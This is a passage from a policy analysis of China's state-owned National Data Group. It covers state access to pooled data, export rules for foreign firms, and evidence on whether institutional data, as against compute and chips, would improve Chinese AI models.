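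The two conditions are important, though, and the public cannot yet check either. By early December 2026, the group had not published a list of the data it may use or the terms for using it. The state that owns the group also supervises it.

This kind of supervision protects people from the company but does little to protect them from the state. Under the Data Security Law, police and state security bodies may obtain data to protect national security or investigate crimes. They must follow "strict approval procedures", but the law does not require a judge's permission. Organisations must cooperate or face fines of up to 500,000 yuan. The privacy law applies to government bodies and limits them to what their duties require. But it also lets them use data without telling the person concerned where notice would interfere with those duties, so a patient might never know there was anything to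 challenge.

Police already had the power to demand records from each hospital and phone company separately before the group existed. Pooling the records would make this easier, because investigators could go to one company for data it had already cleaned, matched and put into a common format. The effect would be smaller if the records stayed with the hospitals and the group held only a catalogue. Investigators could then see which records exist, but would still have to request the files.

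### The American security argument

Staff of USCC, the American congressional commission, argued more broadly in an August 2026 brief that China is using data to improve its economy and also "its intelligence collection and military capabilities". In their view, the commercial programme supports those capabilities even when its immediate aim is economic, because collecting and standardising data makes it "more accessible and usable to the state".

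Most of the evidence in the brief is about exchanges, accounting and public data, and supports the economic half of the argument. For the security half, the staff point to China's data laws and to an April 2026 Commission hearing on Chinese data collection overseas. They leave cyber-enabled collection to a later annual report. Their most specific example is a suspicion that iFlytek, a Chinese AI company with some of the largest data assets on its balance sheet, may have put a value on surveillance data. The United States restricted exports to iFlytek in 2019 over allegations that its voice recognition aided abuses against Uyghurs.

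The brief gives no case in which a dataset traded under the new policy reached an intelligence agency or the army. Such transfers would be secret, so the lack of a public example is weak evidence either way. The legal route exists, and standard formats would help any agency that used it, but whether agencies do use it, and how often, is unknown. The brief also predates the group's launch, so it is an argument about Chinese policy and contains no evidence about the company's conduct. The Commission has not necessarily endorsed it.

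Chinese officials describe the policy as economic development with safeguards. China Daily's account of the launch mentions no intelligence or military uses. In *New measures to enhance data security governance*, a China Daily commentary, Li (2026) insisted that the new risk assessments were meant to make data circulation safer and did not signal tighter limits on data use. Officials openly treat data as a matter of national security, but in their public statements this means protecting Chinese data from leaks and foreigners.

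### What foreign firms may obtain

None of the three laws bars foreign companies from buying general data in China. USCC found that exchanges typically ask a buyer to register as a company with a legal representative. A foreign firm would therefore normally buy through a Chinese subsidiary. The group has not announced whether it will accept such customers.

Moving the data out of China is much harder. Important data and large volumes of personal information must stay in the country unless they pass a security assessment, according to Fangda Partners' *China's New Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (2024). Under export rules from 2024, a company needs an assessment if it sends abroad sensitive information on 10,000 or more people in a year. The stroke dataset is 200 times that size. The same rules give companies some certainty, since they need an assessment for important data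 only if a regulator has told them, or announced publicly, that their data belongs in that class.

Companies in free-trade zones can export some data more easily. Beijing's trial rules provide for a "negative list" of data that needs an assessment, a standard contract or certification before export. Companies in the zone can generally send other data abroad without these steps. Guangdong has a similar scheme, which the province's state security department helps to manage.

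A foreign firm could instead train its model inside China and export only the finished model. This may not avoid the problem, because the Data Security Law defines data as any electronic record of information, which seems to include a model's weights. A model that had memorised patients' details would be especially risky to export.

Foreign court orders create another risk. If an American judge orders a company to produce data stored in China, the company needs Chinese approval before it complies. China can fine the company up to 5 million yuan if it hands over the data without approval and the consequences are serious, but refusing may put it in contempt of the American court. A company that expects lawsuits at home would benefit from keeping its Chinese data and systems separate from the start.

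The hardest risk to plan for is a change in which data counts as sensitive. In *Unpacking the Final Regulations on Network Data Security Management*, the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies, noted that local and industry regulators can still draw up their own catalogues of sensitive data. It also said that vague national security provisions had increased fears of stricter reviews. Under the Data Security Law, the decisions from these reviews are final. A foreign carmaker, for example, could lawfully license road data for its driving system and learn a year later that a regulator had reclassified the data as sensitive.

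## Whether more state-supplied data would improve Chinese AI

Supporters of the National Data Group tend to treat its benefit to AI as obvious. Bian Yongzu, an editor at a Chinese management magazine, told Tao and Ma that a model's quality depends directly on the quality of its data and that really usable data is scarce. The interviews excerpted by China Daily added that large models and "physical AI" need more and more of it. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

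- Developers have nearly used up the public text on the web.
- Much useful data remains locked inside government offices, hospitals, factories and utilities.
- The group can get that data released.
- Developers who receive it will build better AI.

### How much public text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known forecast of when AI developers will run out of text. The first version predicted that high-quality text would run out in 2026 (Fortune, 2024). The 2024 revision predicted that developers would be training on the whole stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate.

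They measured text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Search engines index about 510 trillion tokens, they estimated, though the true figure could be anywhere from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged 10 to 40 per cent of web text good enough for training, and then allowed for developers going over the same text several times. This gave a stock equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years of that growth would use up most of the stock:

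- 10 trillion × 2.4⁴ ≈ 330 trillion tokens

On the same trend, the largest training sets would have reached about 58 trillion tokens in 2026. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, trained its V4 models on 32 to 33 trillion, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek's total is about a twelfth of the estimated stock, although the stock includes every language and a lot of text that is hard to collect.

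USCC says developers have largely exhausted the open web and cites, among other works, the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues, but the forecast's middle date for exhaustion was still two years away. USCC also argues, more safely, that public text no longer gives anyone much of an advantage because every serious developer has it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) cites estimates that web text grows by only 3 per cent a year while the computing power used for pretraining quadruples.

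### Getting more from the same text

Developers have meanwhile found ways to train with less new text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models could train on the same text up to four times with almost no loss, after which new text was much more useful. *Pre-training under infinite compute* combined larger models with groups of models working together, and estimated that the standard method would need about five times as much data to do as well. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) hid random words from models during training, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times the text. Both tests used only a few hundred million tokens, roughly a hundred-thousandth of DeepSeek's corpus, so the gains may be smaller at full scale.

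Another method is to have a model write out the reasoning behind each document. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) compared two models, each trained for 40 billion tokens using the same 10 billion tokens of original documents. Performance levelled off for the model trained on four passes through the documents, while the model trained on one pass with the added reasoning kept improving, especially at mathematics.

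Opinion on fully synthetic text, which models write themselves, has changed quickly. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues called the evidence for it mixed, because models trained repeatedly on their own output can become repetitive and unrealistic. According to the Living Library, a site run by the research group GovLab, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index still did not regard synthetic text as a full substitute for real data in pretraining. *K2-V2* (December 2025), from a team at an Abu Dhabi university, was also cautious. Eleven months later, the same team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) described making about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining. Four of the six new models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens.

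The largest K2-Horizon model ranked first or second on most coding and agent tests against four other open models, including China's GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3. The team also released 21.6 terabytes of its training data, which Chinese developers can download for free. That is less than the combined size of two average datasets in China's official count of high-quality datasets.

Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for human text. A model attempts a task, a checking program scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The Abu Dhabi team used this method for tasks including web search, office work and scientific reasoning. For tasks that a simple program cannot check, DeepSeek had the model grade answers against written criteria, and needed very few human judgements.

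The group therefore has little to offer developers who want to improve a model's mathematics or coding. In medicine, however, no program can work out whether a treatment prevented a second stroke. Someone has to follow the patient and record what happened, and hospitals have those records. They could be more useful for checking a model's answers than as additional training text.

### Which systems need institutional data

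A general chatbot would gain the least from more state-supplied data. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives a rare breakdown of a corpus, built by a South Korean developer that was short of good Korean text. Specialised material on finance, medicine and law made up 0.4 trillion of the corpus's 19.7 trillion tokens, or 2 per cent. The developer generated 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens, more than four times its 1.1 trillion tokens of general Korean text.

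Even a huge release of private text would not postpone the shortage for long. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that adding all the text on social media and messaging apps would delay it by about a year and a half. At the growth rate they used, doubling the usable stock would delay the shortage by just over nine months. The group is very unlikely to double that stock, because much of what its partners hold is tables and readings.

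DeepSeek's description of its training data gives some idea of what developers want. For V4, the company concentrated on long documents, especially scientific papers and technical reports. It also collected more text in other languages and, later in training, added records of AI agents performing tasks. State research institutes could help supply scientific papers, but business registrations and meter readings would add very little.

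The case for state-supplied data is much stronger for industrial systems, which need records of power faults, chemical processes or railway maintenance that are scarce on the web. Medical AI needs scans and case histories just as much, but laws on consent and anonymisation limit access to them.

Most of the data needed to train robots does not exist yet. A robot learning to fold a shirt needs thousands of examples that record the position of every joint and the force of every grip, and government ministries do not hold such records. USCC lists state-funded centres in Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Hubei and elsewhere where people train robots, and robot start-ups also record and simulate movements. The commission's staff think China's factories give the country an advantage, because each newly installed robot produces more data. The group could pay for new recordings or help companies exchange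 them.

The least tested of the four premises is that the group can get data released. In 2019 Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said government agencies controlled 80 per cent of the country's data. But companies now account for most of the growth in data, and the group cannot order companies or agencies to share their data.

### The facial-recognition companies

The best evidence that state data helps AI companies comes from police cameras. In 2019 the founder of a leading Chinese AI company said, "Government data are the biggest source of data for AI firms like us." *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) tested whether such data also led to new products for ordinary customers.

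The three economists identified 7,837 Chinese companies working on facial recognition, searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and found that 1,095 of the companies had won at least one. They counted the new software each company had registered with the industry ministry and used a language model of the time to sort it into commercial, government and general products.

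Winning a government contract brings money, prestige and contacts as well as data, so comparing winners with losers would not isolate the effect of the data. The economists therefore compared companies that had all won contracts with public security agencies. They called a contract "data-rich" if it came from a prefecture (roughly a large city and its surroundings) with more high-resolution surveillance cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" otherwise. Of the companies they could classify, 387 had a data-rich first contract and 532 had a data-scarce one.

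They followed each company's output before and after its first contract. Their calculation removed permanent differences between companies, and changes that affected the whole industry at once. In simplified form, the estimate for the third year after the contract is:

- Effect of richer data = rise after a data-rich contract − rise after a data-scarce contract
- 7.7 − 5.8 = 1.9 additional commercial products per company

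The 1.9 products equal 20.2 per cent of what the companies had produced before their contracts. The companies also produced 2.9 more government software products, an increase of 51.9 per cent. Engineers could evidently do police work without neglecting commercial customers. According to Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), Yang suspects this is because a company can use the same algorithm for both. For example, software that tracks suspects on a street can also track shoppers in a store.

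The companies with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital, so they might have pulled ahead anyway. But the two groups had been growing at similar rates before their contracts, and the result held when the economists allowed for age, funding and earlier output. They tested other explanations too:

- Money and markets: they allowed for the size of the contract, the wealth of the prefecture and the work required.
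- Reputation: they looked at subsidiaries whose parent group had already won a government contract, and so had less to prove.
- Political connections: they left out contracts with Beijing and Shanghai, and then all contracts in a company's home province.

The additional output remained each time. This careful work makes a real effect of data likely, but the size of the effect is less certain. After three years, the 95 per cent range is about 0.8 to 2.9 products. After eighteen months, the estimate was only 0.5, which could easily be chance. The economists inferred access to data from the number of cameras and did not see what each company received. They counted products, whether good or bad, and could not observe profits.

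Another result weakens the case for the group's plan to sell datasets. Companies with data-scarce contracts still released 5.8 more commercial products after three years, three-quarters of the increase at companies with richer data. Some of them were probably growing already, so the contracts don't explain all of the increase. But a contract also gives a developer a paying customer, a specific problem to solve and complaints when the software fails, none of which come with a dataset bought from the group.

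Surveillance video is also unusually easy to reuse. Facial recognition software trained on police video can work with shop cameras, but a model that recognises cracked insulators has few customers outside the power industry. Private companies had no good substitute for street video, whereas a maker of factory software can often get records from its own clients. The contracts in the study predate the 2021 privacy law, which treats facial data as sensitive, so a company that wanted to reuse police video in commercial products today would face much stricter rules.

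Beraja and colleagues suggest that health records and satellite or map data might have similar effects, but they did not test this. They also warn that giving data to selected companies could discourage new competitors. The National Data Group could avoid this by selling to everyone on equal terms, but it would then give up the close working relationship that probably helped the facial-recognition companies.

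The official evidence on open public data is mostly success stories. USCC reports that the NDA has published 100 of them, including one about a system in Wuhan that used traffic data to improve medicine deliveries. Such examples don't show how many similar projects failed or whether the deliveries would have improved anyway. Chinese governments had published 478,205 open datasets by 2025, more than the 363,521 on the American government's site in August 2026, but having more government datasets does not by itself put a country ahead in AI.

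### Data or chips

A lack of Chinese government records is a poor explanation for why Chinese models trail American ones, because American developers don't have those records either. In its technical report, DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the best models by three to six months in reasoning, where it fell slightly short of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. V4 matched the leading Chinese open models on agent tasks. Developers in both countries have released stronger models since, and in December 2026 the best Chinese ones were still some months behind.

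DeepSeek's results are a better clue. The company trained a small V4 model, Flash, and a large one, Pro, on almost the same amount of text. The table compares both with the older V3.2, using versions of all three from before the final stages of training. Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and these models use only some of them for each token.

| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
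| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| Knowledge recalled without looking it up (FACTS Parametric) | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| Difficult exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| Programming (BigCodeBench) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |

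Pro did almost twice as well as Flash at recalling facts, and DeepSeek attributes Flash's weaker knowledge to its smaller size. A developer can therefore have the text but lack the computing power to train and run a model large enough to retain it. The table also contains some evidence that better data helps. Flash beat V3.2 on three of the four tests with less than half the parameters, which DeepSeek attributes partly to better data, along with changes to the model's design and training.

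A rough calculation shows how much computing it would take to use up the web. Xu and colleagues give the usual formula for a standard model:

- Calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

By this formula, training V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ calculations (6 × 49 billion parameters × 33 trillion tokens), counting only the parameters it uses for each token. Villalobos and colleagues expected the first model trained on all public text to need about 5 × 10²⁸, roughly 5,000 times as many. Training that model would take almost nine months on all the computing capacity China had in June 2026, running at its full theoretical speed and doing nothing else. DeepSeek could train on all public text sooner by keeping its model the same size, but it would still need twelve times as much computing as it did for V4-Pro.

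Chinese developers cannot easily buy more advanced chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and American rules limit what it can make for Chinese customers. Chinese chips are filling part of the gap. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of the V4 models on a cluster of Ascend chips, which the Chinese company Huawei designs. This kind of training normally takes much less computing than pretraining.

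American developers also have more money. Private investment in AI in 2025 was about $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to AI Index figures reported by ComplexDiscovery. This ratio of 23 to 1 overstates the difference in funding because private investment excludes much of what the Chinese state spends. The group's promised capital, a little over $4 billion, equals about a third of China's private investment. Spending it on data may still be sensible if export controls block the purchase of the best chips.

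DeepSeek has worked hard to reduce the number of chips it needs. When processing a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the calculations that V3.2 needed for each new token, and a tenth of the working memory for earlier tokens. A few thousand good fault records would not reduce DeepSeek's need for chips, but they could make a small model useful to a grid company, and such a model needs far fewer chips. The group's data is therefore more likely to help Chinese companies use AI in particular industries than to help DeepSeek catch up with OpenAI.

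### A world first?

In China National Radio's *国家数据集团成立 加快构建全国一体化数据市场* (2026), a repost from state television, the NDA adviser Zhang Xianghong called creating a national-level data group a pioneering trial even by world standards. This is true only in a narrow sense, because many governments supply data to AI developers and researchers, though usually through a public agency, a website or a set of rules.

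Britain's Labour Party promised a National Data Library in its 2024 election manifesto, to bring together existing research data programmes. In January 2025, a plan commissioned by the new government recommended opening at least five valuable public datasets to AI researchers. India's government launched AIKosh, a website where developers can find datasets, models and tools, in March 2025. Neither project needed a new company with 30 billion yuan of capital, but China's National Data Group also has to connect the data systems of 31 provinces.

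State companies sold data before the National Data Group existed. Britain's national mapping agency, Ordnance Survey, has been a government-owned company since 2015 and licenses its maps to businesses. In China, the state logistics data company in Shanghai opened almost two years before the group. The group seems to be the first national company to combine selling data from many industries, building the infrastructure for it and supplying AI developers.

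The European Union's data spaces resemble the group's network plans more closely. The EU wants organisations in fields such as health, farming and transport to share data under common rules while keeping it in their own systems. Under a law in force since March 2025, hospitals and other holders will have to supply many kinds of health data from 2029 for approved purposes, including training AI. Researchers and companies will apply to a public authority for access and work with the data in a secure environment, and patients will be able to opt out. The National Data Group has no such law to rely on, so it has to reach an agreement with each hospital or its local government.
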